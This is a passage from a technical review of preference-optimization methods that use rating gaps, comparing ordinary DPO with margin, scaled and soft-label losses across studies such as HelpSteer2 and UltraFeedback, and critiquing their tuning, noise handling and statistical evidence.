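The scaled loss can improve a model even if the gap doesn't measure preference strength at all, because wide-gap pairs are more likely to have the right winner. Suppose an AI judge overrates long answers, and a developer has 100 pairs in which the concise answer is better, always by the same amount. Because of its bias, the judge rates the concise answer higher in only 21 of the 70 pairs with a small rating gap, but it does so in 27 of the 30 pairs with a large gap.

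Under the ordinary loss, the concise answer wins 48 of 100 comparisons, so the model learns a slight preference for length. With a weight of 3 on the wide-gap pairs, the concise answer wins 102 of 160 weighted comparisons, or 64 percent, and the model learns the right preference. Discarding the close pairs would work even better, since 90 percent of the remaining labels are correct. The preference was equally strong in every pair, so the whole gain comes from label accuracy.

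Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so a loss that gives slight preferences less weight should be less affected by those mistakes. The argument fails if a judge's largest gaps come from its biases, since the scaled loss would then give the worst labels the most weight.

In that example, every pair with the same gap had the same weight, whichever answer won. But rating errors can also make the weight depend on the winner. If the worse response comes out ahead only through error, it will usually be ahead by less than the better response would have been. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what happens then. If records favouring A have an average weight of *g*<sub>A</sub> and records favouring B have an average weight of *g*<sub>B</sub>,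 the learned lead is

$$u = \log \frac{p}{1 - p} + \log \frac{g_A}{g_B}$$

When the two weights are equal, the second term disappears and the scaled loss gives the same answer as the ordinary loss. When they differ, the scaled loss can correct for label noise or create a new error. Suppose 86 percent of judges truly prefer A, but 15 percent of the labels are flipped at random. A then wins only 75 percent of the records. If records favouring A have twice the weight of those favouring B, the learned lead rises from 1.10 to 1.79, which corresponds to the original 86 percent. But if the labels were accurate and the true share was 75 percent, the same weights would make the model overconfident.

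The right ratio of weights depends on both the strength of the preference and the noise rate, which Qu and colleagues treat as separate quantities. With 15 percent of labels flipped, their formula gives the following:

| True share preferring A | Share of records favouring A | Weight ratio that restores the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 1.13 |
| 86% | 75% | 2.00 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 4.31 |

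With no label noise, the right ratio is always 1, however strong the preference. By this standard, a strong preference alone is no reason to give one verdict more weight than the opposite one. A rating gap combines strength and reliability in one number, so it matches the right ratio only by chance.

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, reach a compatible result for weights based on how uncertain a pair looks. If the weight doesn't depend on the label once the pair is known, training still recovers the true preference probabilities, provided the labels follow those probabilities. If it does depend on the label, they bound the shift from the unweighted result at roughly (1 − *w*<sub>min</sub>)ε, where ε is the share of wrong labels and *w*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest weight on a scale that ends at 1. With 20 percent wrong labels, raising the smallest weight from 0.05 to 0.5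 would cut the bound from 0.19 to 0.10. The shift could be towards the truth or away from it.

Abas and colleagues also warn against calculating weights from the model in training. Pairs that the model already favours could get more weight, which would make it favour them more. Rating gaps fixed before training avoid this loop. Qu and colleagues' method carries some of this risk because it learns each pair's weight from the model's current scores. They tested it by randomly flipping labels in two datasets. On summaries with 20 percent of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogues with 40 percent flipped, the method barely distinguished correct pairs from flipped ones, with average weights of 0.52 and 0.50 respectively.

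Rating errors mostly reverse weak preferences, whereas random flips reverse strong and weak ones equally often. A rating gap is therefore more useful for spotting wrong labels than it would be under random flips, but any gain from the scaled loss is harder to interpret. To find out whether the gap adds information about preference strength, a researcher would have to correct the mislabelled pairs and then check whether weighting by the gap still helps.

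## Training on rating gaps: offsets, soft labels and directly judged strength

Most experiments train one model with ordinary DPO and another with a loss that uses the gap, on the same pairs, without first correcting the wrong labels. They can therefore show whether using the gap helps, but not why. The apparent size of any gain also depends on whether the researchers tuned both methods equally and on who judged the results.

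### Offsets from exact scores

The earliest of the main tests, by Amini and colleagues in 2024, used models that are now obsolete. They trained with the margin loss and called the margin an *offset*. In two of their three tasks, a classifier defined what counted as a good response, so the scores were exact. In one, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews, and in the other, GPT-Neo-2.7B learned to write less toxic text. No pair was mislabelled by the classifier's standard, so a gain from the offset couldn't come from avoiding mislabelled pairs.

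Amini and colleagues trained models with both methods over the same range of β values, which control how close a model stays to its starting point. They measured each trained model's average score and its distance from the starting model, then identified the results that no other run beat on both. The offset method produced all of these results with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs of reviews, and 66 percent of them with 7,500 pairs.

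In the toxicity task, ordinary DPO hardly reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO with an offset cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, ordinary DPO nearly caught up. This sudden improvement suggests that ordinary DPO may have needed only a little more training.

The margin in both tasks was the logarithm of the score gap *g*, which turns the loss into

$$-\log \sigma(d - \log g) = \log\left(1 + g\,e^{-d}\right)$$

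A gap of 1 gives a margin of zero, which is the same as ordinary DPO. A smaller gap gives a negative margin, so the pair has less effect than under ordinary DPO. The table shows how strongly a pair pushes the model when the two responses start with equal implicit rewards. Under ordinary DPO, that push is 0.50 whatever the gap.

| Score gap | Margin (logarithm of the gap) | Push with this margin | Push if the margin is the gap itself |
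|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

In the film-review task, scores ran from 0 to 0.5 for reviews the classifier called negative and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. Two reviews of the same kind therefore always had a negative margin, while a positive and a negative review had a margin of at most 0.69. The offset weakened the push from close pairs more than it strengthened the push from wide ones. When the lead *d* is large, the loss is roughly the ordinary loss multiplied by the gap *g*, so it works much like a scaled loss.

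Part of the gain may therefore come from relaxing the margin on close pairs rather than raising it on wide ones. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Amini and colleagues also beat ordinary DPO when they used the gap itself as the margin. That margin is never negative, so it can't relax any pair. But models trained that way had to move more than twice as far from their starting point to reach the same score.

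### Human ratings of summaries

The third task is closer to ordinary preference data. People had rated summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7, and Amini and colleagues paired summaries of the same post whenever their ratings differed. They did not filter out noisy pairs, so the data included one-point gaps that rating error could easily have reversed. They trained GPT-J-6B with the same β for both methods and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries of 100 new posts at each of five temperatures.

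| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset's win rate over ordinary DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

With 100 posts, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Only the 62 percent is clearly above an even split, and if the methods were equally good, at least one of five independent tests would land that far from 50 percent about one time in ten. The figures average 53.6 percent. Amini and colleagues also report a significant advantage for the offset at temperature 0 when they compared each method with human-written summaries, but the offset won only 51 percent of direct comparisons at that temperature.

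The paper describes the offset for this task as the "log difference" between the two ratings, which could mean either the logarithm of the gap or the difference between the two logarithms.

| Ratings | Logarithm of the gap | Difference between the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 7 | 1.79 | 1.95 |

If the offset was the logarithm of the gap, it was zero for pairs rated one point apart, so they were trained with ordinary DPO. If it was the difference between the logarithms of the two ratings, a one-point gap produced an offset more than four times as large at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Neither version gives a negative offset with whole-number ratings, so a looser requirement on close pairs can't explain any gain on the summaries.

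### Margins proportional to the rating gap

In a larger test, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) multiplied each gap between GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback by a constant and used the result as the margin (*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*).

Viano and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why gaps should help. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a quality lead of 4 wins 98.2 percent of comparisons, and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8 percent. A model trained only on which response won needs many pairs to distinguish these leads, while an accurate rating gap shows the difference directly. The researchers prove that accurate gaps can greatly reduce the data needed when quality varies widely. Their guarantee also covers inaccurate gaps, but the developer must then choose the constant according to how inaccurate the gaps are, and that is rarely known.

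The experiments started from versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4's on two question sets, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, for six tests in total. The proportional margin came first in three. A variant that penalises any difference between the model's lead and the rating gap came first in two, and an older method that resembles soft labels came first in one. Methods that used only the winners or only the ratings never came first.

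However, tuning was unequal because Viano and colleagues tried five constants on Zephyr-7B and kept the best, but left ordinary DPO at its usual settings. They chose the constant by its results on AlpacaEval, which was also one of the final tests. The win rates below are apparently against GPT-4 and have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.5 points.

| Margin per rating point | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
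| 0.1 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 23.4% |
| 4 | 17.8% |
| 10 | 16.0% |
| 12.5 | 15.2% |
| Model before preference training | 15.1% |

A margin of 0.1 per point is nearly the same as ordinary DPO, and it left the model worse than before training. The usual settings may therefore have been a poor fit for ordinary DPO here, which would make the gain from using the gap look larger than it is. The results for Llama and Mistral are more reliable because Viano and colleagues reused the constant from Zephyr instead of picking the best one for each model.

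For much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, they retuned the competing methods too, and the benefit of ratings was even clearer. The best constant also changed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best setting for trust in the ratings implied margins about 20 times as large, if β stayed the same. The ratings were the same, so the best margin does not simply measure how strongly judges prefer the winner.

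Viano and colleagues did not remove noisy pairs, but they deliberately added errors by swapping the two ratings in up to 30 percent of pairs. With a margin of 1 per point, the swaps barely changed the results, while with a margin of 4 per point the model quickly got worse. This test is milder than it looks because the recorded winner stayed the same and only the size and sign of the gap were wrong. In data built from ratings, an error large enough to reverse the gap would also reverse the recorded winner.

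### Soft labels from ratings and votes

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, used soft labels, despite the method's name. They calculated the target probability from the rating gap with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$t = \sigma(\gamma \times \text{rating gap})$$

Kim and colleagues tuned the conversion constant γ for accuracy on held-out pairs. For a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback, the best constant gave a target of 75 percent for a one-point gap, 90 percent for a two-point gap and 96 percent for a three-point gap. For the 2-billion-parameter version, it gave 90 percent for a one-point gap. Both models used the same ratings, so at least one of the two one-point targets must be wrong as a measure of how many judges prefer the winner.

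Kim and colleagues also trained on 55,000 pairs of Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using the difference in net votes as the gap. Votes are a rougher measure than ratings because a reply's total also depends on how many people saw it. They deliberately kept many close pairs, which other developers often leave out. Both methods used a version of UltraFeedback with known faulty ratings removed, but the main comparison removed no other noisy pairs.

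GPT-4 scored the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | not reported | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

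The gains on UltraFeedback are small, and Kim and colleagues reported no margins of error. Removing the 6 percent of pairs with tied ratings lowered ordinary DPO's score from 7.40 to 6.93, a drop more than three times as large as the gain from soft labels on the same model. They also reported whichever saved version of each model did best on MT-bench, so the scores are probably somewhat high for both methods. GPT-4 supplied both the UltraFeedback ratings and the final scores, so models may have scored higher for learning GPT-4's preferences.

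The gains on Reddit votes are much larger, especially for the 7B model, which ordinary DPO made worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise in human preferences. A difference of one or two votes is weak evidence of which reply is better, and a target near 50 percent keeps the model from learning much from it. This is a good reason to use soft labels on noisy data, but it means the gain may have little to do with preference strength.

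One experiment used the same softened target for every UltraFeedback pair, to test whether softening would work without depending on the rating gap. The score was 7.12, lower than ordinary DPO's, so varying the target with the gap seemed to matter.

Soft labels also improved *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence in a response matches how often that response wins. The 7B model's average calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.097 on existing sets of preferences, most of them human. Calibration comes closer than a win rate to testing whether a model has learned preference strength, because verdicts should agree with the model on about 70 percent of the pairs where it is 70 percent confident. But softer targets generally make a model less confident, and Kim and colleagues did not report the calibration error with uniform softening.

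Soft labels stop rewarding a lead beyond a certain size (3.3 for a three-point gap when γ is 1.1), which probably explains why they also reduced overfitting. During a third pass through the data, ordinary DPO's leads on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while with soft labels the leads stayed moderate and the score rose.

Kim and colleagues trained reward models on the same targets, with mixed results. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63.6 to 65.7 percent for the 2B model and from 73.3 to 74.6 percent for the 7B model, but the 7B model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2 to 64.1 percent. Soft labels gave no improvement when the reward models picked the best of 16 responses. They helped slightly with 256 responses, where a reward model has more chances to pick one it overrates.

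### Comparing one preference with another

A developer can also measure strength directly by showing a judge two pairs of responses and asking which preference is stronger, without asking for a number. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses these answers to set margins. If a judge prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, training uses the model's current lead for C over D as the margin for A over B. This method doesn't require the steps on a rating scale to be equal, but the judge must be able to compare strength across prompts, because the pairs can come from different ones.

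In their main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues took about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used the rating gaps to decide which of two preferences was stronger. They collected no new judgments, so all the methods drew on the same ratings. They made 120,000 strength comparisons in two ways. *Random* sampling matched pairs at random, while *balanced* sampling (called "iterative" in the paper) made each pair the stronger one in the same number of comparisons.

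The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B over six runs. For the win rates, UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO. AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. Accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs in which the model favoured the higher-rated response.

| Method | Win rate over ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval win rate | Accuracy |
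|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 11.7% | 71.2% |
| Margin equal to the rating gap | 61.3% | 12.4% | 71.9% |
| Loss scaled by the rating gap | 53.7% | 11.0% | 72.1% |
| Strength comparisons, random | 62.4% | 14.2% | 71.1% |
| Strength comparisons, balanced | 57.8% | 12.3% | 80.0% |

Margins taken directly from the ratings clearly beat ordinary DPO when scored by UltraRM, but the improvement on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error. UltraRM was trained on the same ratings that set the margins, so its scores may be biased towards models that fit those ratings closely. Its judgements also matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69 percent of a sample of 512 prompts. Random strength comparisons did about as well as rating margins when scored by UltraRM and somewhat better on AlpacaEval. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

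The methods used the same learning rate and β, and Chittepu and colleagues removed no noisy pairs. They used the rating gap as the margin without tuning a constant. This probably didn't put rating margins at a great disadvantage, because a margin of one unit per rating point was also the best setting for Zephyr-7B in Viano and colleagues' test.

### Better classification, worse writing

Balanced sampling produced by far the best accuracy, but UltraRM judged its text weaker than the text from rating margins. This seems to be because of the pairs it emphasises. Training directly reinforces only the stronger preference in each comparison. With random sampling, the pairs with the widest gaps are trained on about four times each and those with the narrowest almost never, while balanced sampling trains on nearly all pairs twice. Chittepu and colleagues found that balanced sampling improved accuracy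 on close pairs and reduced it on wide ones. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but getting a wide pair wrong probably harms the model's text more.

They suggest that balanced sampling overfits to noisy close pairs. But random errors alone can't explain the high accuracy, because a model can't predict them in new pairs. The model must have learned a consistent pattern in UltraFeedback's close ratings, which might reflect a real quality difference or a habit of the AI judge.

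That knowledge didn't come from the strength comparisons. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped half of them at random, leaving no information about which preference was stronger, accuracy with balanced sampling rose slightly.

The effect of such errors on the quality of the text is less clear. In the test with random flips, win rates fell as the number of errors grew. In another test, errors were more common when two preferences had similar strength. At the noisiest setting, labels for which preference was stronger were right only 53 percent of the time when the rating gaps differed by two points. Yet random sampling still won 59 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 56 percent at the least noisy setting. Chittepu and colleagues call this robustness, but it could also mean that much of the gain doesn't depend on knowing which preference is stronger.

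### Strength judged by a model

Chittepu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini compare preferences directly, using 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and dropped the comparisons it called ties. Models trained on its answers won 62.2 percent of the time against ordinary DPO, while models trained with rating margins won 56.9 percent. On AlpacaEval, the win rates were 11.1 and 10.4 percent, too close to show which was better. The scaled loss had the best accuracy, at 64.0 percent, but models trained with it wrote text hardly better than ordinary DPO's.

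Of these tests, only this one had a judge compare the strength of preferences, but other things changed too. GPT-4.1-mini is newer than GPT-4, which gave the ratings, so its answers may simply have been better. Each pair also produced two strength comparisons, which doubled the number of training examples.

The amount of training makes a large difference. In a separate test with 7,500 pairs, again with UltraFeedback's ratings deciding which preference was stronger, rating margins won 60 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO. Random strength comparisons won 57 percent with one comparison per pair, 71 percent with two and 77 percent with four. The paper reports a 17-point advantage over rating margins on small datasets, but that figure comes from versions with four or eight times as many training examples, and rating margins were slightly ahead when the numbers were equal.

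On the full dataset, Chittepu and colleagues gave the other methods a second training pass. The win rate fell from 61.3 to 56.1 percent with the margin loss and rose from 53.7 to 59.5 percent with the scaled loss. Because the better method changed with the second pass, a test at a single training length can't show which is the better way to use a gap.

*Graded Preference Optimization for Limb-Motion Captioning* (2026) trained three models to describe movement, using grades of severity instead of rating gaps, and found that margins worked slightly better than weights. Margins alone raised the main score by 0.4 to 1.9 points over DPO, and weights alone by 0.3 to 1.1. Using both worked best for all three models.

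### When a wide gap is not the most useful

These methods generally give pairs with wide gaps more influence, but a wide gap doesn't always make a pair more useful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) kept the best response to each prompt as the winner and varied the quality of the rejected one. Results didn't steadily improve or worsen as the gap widened. The quality of the winning response mattered much more.

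Gains from training on rating gaps may also be due to the quality of the winning responses. Ratings of 9 and 5 have the same gap as ratings of 5 and 1, but the winner is excellent in the first pair and mediocre in the second. The widest gaps require a highly rated winner, so favouring them also favours pairs with good winners. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods ignore the individual ratings and might do better if they used them.

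Another objection is that a fixed margin ignores whether the model already ranks a pair correctly. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that large margins waste training on pairs that it does. Their method gives those pairs no margin and gives larger margins to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, and they report better results than existing forms of DPO. But a pair can appear to be ranked incorrectly because its label is wrong, and a larger margin then pushes the model harder towards the mistake.

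*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) reverses the usual weighting. It uses a reward model to estimate the gap, then gives more weight to pairs with small gaps and less to those with large gaps, on the grounds that the model being trained has more to learn from close pairs. This also worked, though only in one summarisation task with one family of models.

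## HelpSteer2: ratings, comparisons and training on the same pairs

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, the same annotators rated two responses, then said which was better and by how much. The gaps between their ratings matched their stated preference strengths far more closely than in any study that used separate annotators for ratings and comparisons. The researchers then trained models on each kind of judgment. Weighting pairs by stated preference strength seemed to improve reward models but made almost no difference to DPO.

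### Two judgments in one sitting

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the ratings first, in *HelpSteer2*. They gathered two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, most of them questions people had asked ChatGPT and shared online. The two responses always came from different sources, mainly NVIDIA models of various sizes. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. A helpfulness score of 4 meant the response did exactly what the user wanted, and a 0 meant it missed the point completely.

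HelpSteer2 had annotators rate the two responses one after the other so that the gap in their scores would reflect how much better one was. These ratings are therefore partly comparative, like the joint ratings in UltraFeedback.

After rating both responses, each annotator called one of them "slightly better", "better" or "much better" and explained why. They could not choose a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" was only for responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, and "much better" applied when one response was correct and the other incorrect. Annotators who saw no other difference were told to prefer the shorter response.

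Three to five people judged each pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences, each on a scale from −3 to 3, and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped 10 percent of pairs because even these three preferences were more than two points apart, and then 22 percent of the rest because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs for training and validation. The helpfulness ratings had already gone through similar steps.

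### How closely the gaps tracked stated strength

The correlation between the helpfulness gap and the stated preference was 0.90. The gap was one point for 58.0 percent of slight preferences and 3 or 4 points for 93.4 percent of "much better" preferences.

The paper's percentages also give a rough estimate of how often each method produced a tie. This estimate includes the pairs with no overall preference, which the researchers later dropped.

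| Helpfulness ratings | No overall preference | One response preferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 14.6% | 12.2% | 26.8% |
| Different | 7.4% | 65.8% | 73.2% |
| Total | 22.0% | 78.0% | |

Annotators had no overall preference in 54.5 percent of pairs with equal ratings and about 10 percent of pairs with different ratings. For the crowdworkers in *Peering Through Preferences*, the equivalent figures were 33 and 30 percent, so equal ratings were a much better predictor of no preference in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 annotators still preferred one response in the other 45.5 percent of equally rated pairs, or about one in eight of all pairs.

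Annotators could not choose a tie, so "no overall preference" in this dataset means that they disagreed. For example, two might slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefer the other.

As with Song and colleagues' correlation, agreement about the winner could account for most of the 0.90. Based on the published figures, judges slightly preferred one response in about 33 percent of pairs, called one "better" in 28 percent and "much better" in 17 percent. If the rating gaps had the same distribution and the two methods always agreed on the winner or on a tie, the correlation would be 0.84 even if the size of the gap were unrelated to the strength of the preference.

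The figures for slight and strong preferences are more convincing, since the typical gap clearly grew with stated strength. However, they show the typical gap for each strength of preference, and a developer needs to predict the strength from the gap. If a quarter of all pairs had gaps of 3 or 4, for instance, only about 63 percent of those pairs would be "much better" preferences. The paper also pools gaps from all parts of the scale, so it doesn't test the strong claim.

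### Why the match is so close

The most obvious reason is that each annotator gave both judgments in one sitting. Someone who has just rated two responses 4 and 1 has more or less stated a strong preference already and would contradict themselves by choosing the lower-rated one. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study also did both tasks, but at different times. Their rating gaps had a correlation of only 0.55 with the strength of preference they stated, so having the same people do both tasks is apparently not enough to make the two match closely.

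Averaging also removed a lot of error. Agreement between annotators on the stated preferences was 0.489 in the raw data, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers and dropped the disputed pairs, and to 0.878 after they also excluded near-ties. Some of that rise is automatic, because discarding the answers that disagree makes the remaining ones look more consistent.

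In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those the original researchers had discarded. They converted each annotator's rating gap into a preference and found a kappa of 0.389. One annotator's gap is therefore much less reliable than the averages behind the 0.90 correlation. The kappa is also lower than the 0.489 for raw stated preferences, which suggests that people agree more when they compare responses directly. However, the two studies grouped the answers differently, so their kappas aren't strictly comparable.

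The responses were probably also easier to tell apart, because they came from models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters, whereas Bansal and colleagues drew all of theirs from Alpaca-7B.

Finally, HelpSteer2 provides some evidence against the idea that people switch criteria when they compare responses instead of rating them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used a language model to classify the annotators' written reasons for each preference. It classified 78 percent as discussing helpfulness, 61 percent as discussing correctness and only 6 percent as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. But these annotators had just rated helpfulness and correctness, which may have shaped both their choices and their explanations.

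A developer who subtracts two scores an AI judge gave in separate calls has few of these advantages, especially if both responses came from the same model. The 0.90 is better read as what rating gaps can achieve under favourable conditions.

### Training on converted ratings

If rating gaps match preferences this well, pairs made from ratings should be nearly as good for training as direct comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they scored on the roughly 3,000 pairs in RewardBench. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

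The reward model trained on converted ratings scored 92.9, and the one trained on direct preferences scored 93.7. But both runs started from a model that had already been trained to predict the helpfulness ratings as numbers, and that model scored 93.0. Training on the converted pairs could add very little, since they contained only information from those same ratings. The test therefore shows that direct preferences may add something to ratings, but not how the two would compare if the starting model had been trained on neither.

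Both runs used the scaled loss. For the converted pairs, the weights were presumably the helpfulness gaps, which would make this the paper's only test of training on rating gaps themselves. The researchers report no run with the ordinary loss on the same pairs, so the result can't show whether weighting by the size of the gap helped.

The DPO test is fairer because the starting model had not been trained on either set of judgments. Both runs used ordinary DPO with the same search over settings.

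| Training data | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1% | 55.7% | 8.22 |
| Direct preferences | 40.4% | 52.8% | 8.66 |
| Converted ratings | 32.6% | 47.7% | 8.61 |

On AlpacaEval, the model trained on ratings converted into preferences scored 7.8 points lower than the model trained on direct preferences, a difference of more than three standard errors. On two of the three tests, training on the converted ratings left the model worse than it was before training. In a conference presentation of the work, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues say that converting ratings into preferences is not sufficient.

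The difference is surprisingly large for two datasets that overlap so much. By the reconstruction above, about nine tenths of the pairs with different ratings also had an overall preference, and the high correlation implies that the winner was usually the same. The datasets differ mainly in their close pairs. The one converted from ratings includes pairs on which the annotators had split, and leaves out pairs that were rated equally but still had a preference, which make up about a sixth of the direct preferences. These close pairs may matter a great deal, or some of the difference may be due to chance. The researchers report only one training run for each dataset, and the standard errors cover only the choice of test questions.

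### Weighting pairs by stated strength

The comparison of losses used stated preference strength, not rating gaps. The margin loss used this strength as its margin and the scaled loss used it as its weight, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The experiment can therefore show what a fairly reliable measure of strength adds to training, but not whether noisier rating gaps would add as much.

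The researchers trained a model with each loss from scratch, meaning from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and another from the model that had learned to predict ratings. The table gives the overall RewardBench scores.

| Loss | From scratch | From the rating-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss beat the ordinary loss by 1.2 points when training started from scratch and by 1.0 when it started from the rating-trained model. It was the only loss that improved on the rating-trained model's score of 93.0. Training only on which response was preferred lowered that score slightly, to 92.7.

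The model that predicted the ratings as numbers scored 93.0, about the same as the best model trained from scratch on preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it.

The weights shifted the balance of the training data toward stronger preferences. Slight preferences made up about 43 percent of the pairs but 24 percent of the total weight. "Much better" preferences made up about 21 percent of the pairs and 36 percent of the weight.

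The margin loss may have been at a disadvantage because its margins were 1, 2 and 3 units of reward, and the researchers didn't tune a constant to convert stated strength into those units. In experiments by Viano and colleagues, the choice of that constant changed the results a great deal. The scaled loss used equally arbitrary weights of 1, 2 and 3, but they didn't set a target for the gap between the two responses' rewards.

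Most of the scaled loss's advantage came from Chat Hard, where it led the ordinary loss by 3.2 points when training started from scratch and by 2.8 when it started from the rating-trained model. In the other categories it was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. *RewardBench* (2024) describes Chat Hard as a mixture of trick questions and pairs with similar ratings. In many of the category's pairs, the worse response is written in much the same style as the better one but answers a subtly different question.

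This suggests that the gain may have come from what the strong preferences were about, and had little to do with strength itself. Under the annotation guidelines, slight preferences were about clarity and formatting, while strong ones were usually about correctness or following instructions. Weighting by stated strength therefore also gave more weight to correctness than to style, and Chat Hard tests whether a model does the same. A dataset with different guidelines might not show the same gain.

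### How firm the reward-model gain is

Differences of about one point are small for this benchmark. *RM-R1* (2025) lists 358 pairs in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, and 740 and 1,431 in the other two categories. At those sizes, the choice of questions alone gives each overall score a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but how much more depends on how many questions they answered differently, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues do not report. The lead on Chat Hard is about 13 to 15 questions.

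The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which models to report. For each loss, they tried three learning rates and saved a version of the model every 10 steps. They then tested the three versions with the lowest validation loss, plus the last one, and reported the best RewardBench score. Each figure in the table is therefore the best of up to a dozen scores. This inflated all the figures and made the ranking of the losses depend more on luck, but it didn't obviously favour any one loss because each had the same number of attempts.

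The maintainers of RewardBench found that 42 prompts in the training data partly overlapped with prompts in the benchmark, often only because they shared a template. Retraining without those prompts, about 0.4 percent of the total, lowered the best score from 93.7 to 93.3. The drop could come from removing the overlap or from ordinary variation between runs. Either way, the score can change by 0.4 points without any improvement in the loss.

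The scaled loss did come first from both starting points, which makes pure luck less likely. But its lead over the margin loss was not consistent when Afsharrad and colleagues trained smaller models on the same stated strengths. These are their RewardBench averages:

| Model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
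| Zephyr-7B | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% |

A different loss performed best for each of the three models. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the variation is probably noise. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data, whereas Wang, Bukharin and colleagues stopped after one because further training caused overfitting. There is no comparable score for the ordinary loss, so these results can't confirm or refute the gain from using strength at all.

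The same study also tested more directly whether the models had learned preference strength. Using Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers fitted boundaries that sorted the gap between each model's scores for two responses into one of seven degrees, from "much worse" through a tie to "much better". On new pairs, the model trained with the scaled loss predicted the right degree 11 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for soft labels and 16 percent for the margin loss. Calling every pair a tie would have been right about 21 percent of the time. All three models had probably overfitted, so the test is weak evidence about which loss is best, but it provides no evidence that the scaled loss teaches a model how strong preferences are.

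### Almost no difference in DPO

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also used the three losses in DPO. The AlpacaEval column gives standard errors in brackets.

| Loss | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.4% (1.7) | 52.8% | 8.66 |
| Margin | 41.1% (1.7) | 52.6% | 8.58 |
| Scaled | 41.0% (1.7) | 52.9% | 8.74 |

The paper describes the scaled version as the best, but the scores are too close to show that it is. Its clearest lead is on MT-Bench, which the researchers also used to choose a checkpoint for each model.

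The settings make this a weak test of margins in particular. The best margin run used a β of 0.001, so to gain a lead of 1, the model would have had to change the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 1,000. It almost certainly never came close. If every lead stayed near zero, margins of 1, 2 and 3 multiplied each pair's gradient by about 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9 compared with ordinary DPO, which made the margin loss a mild form of the scaled loss.

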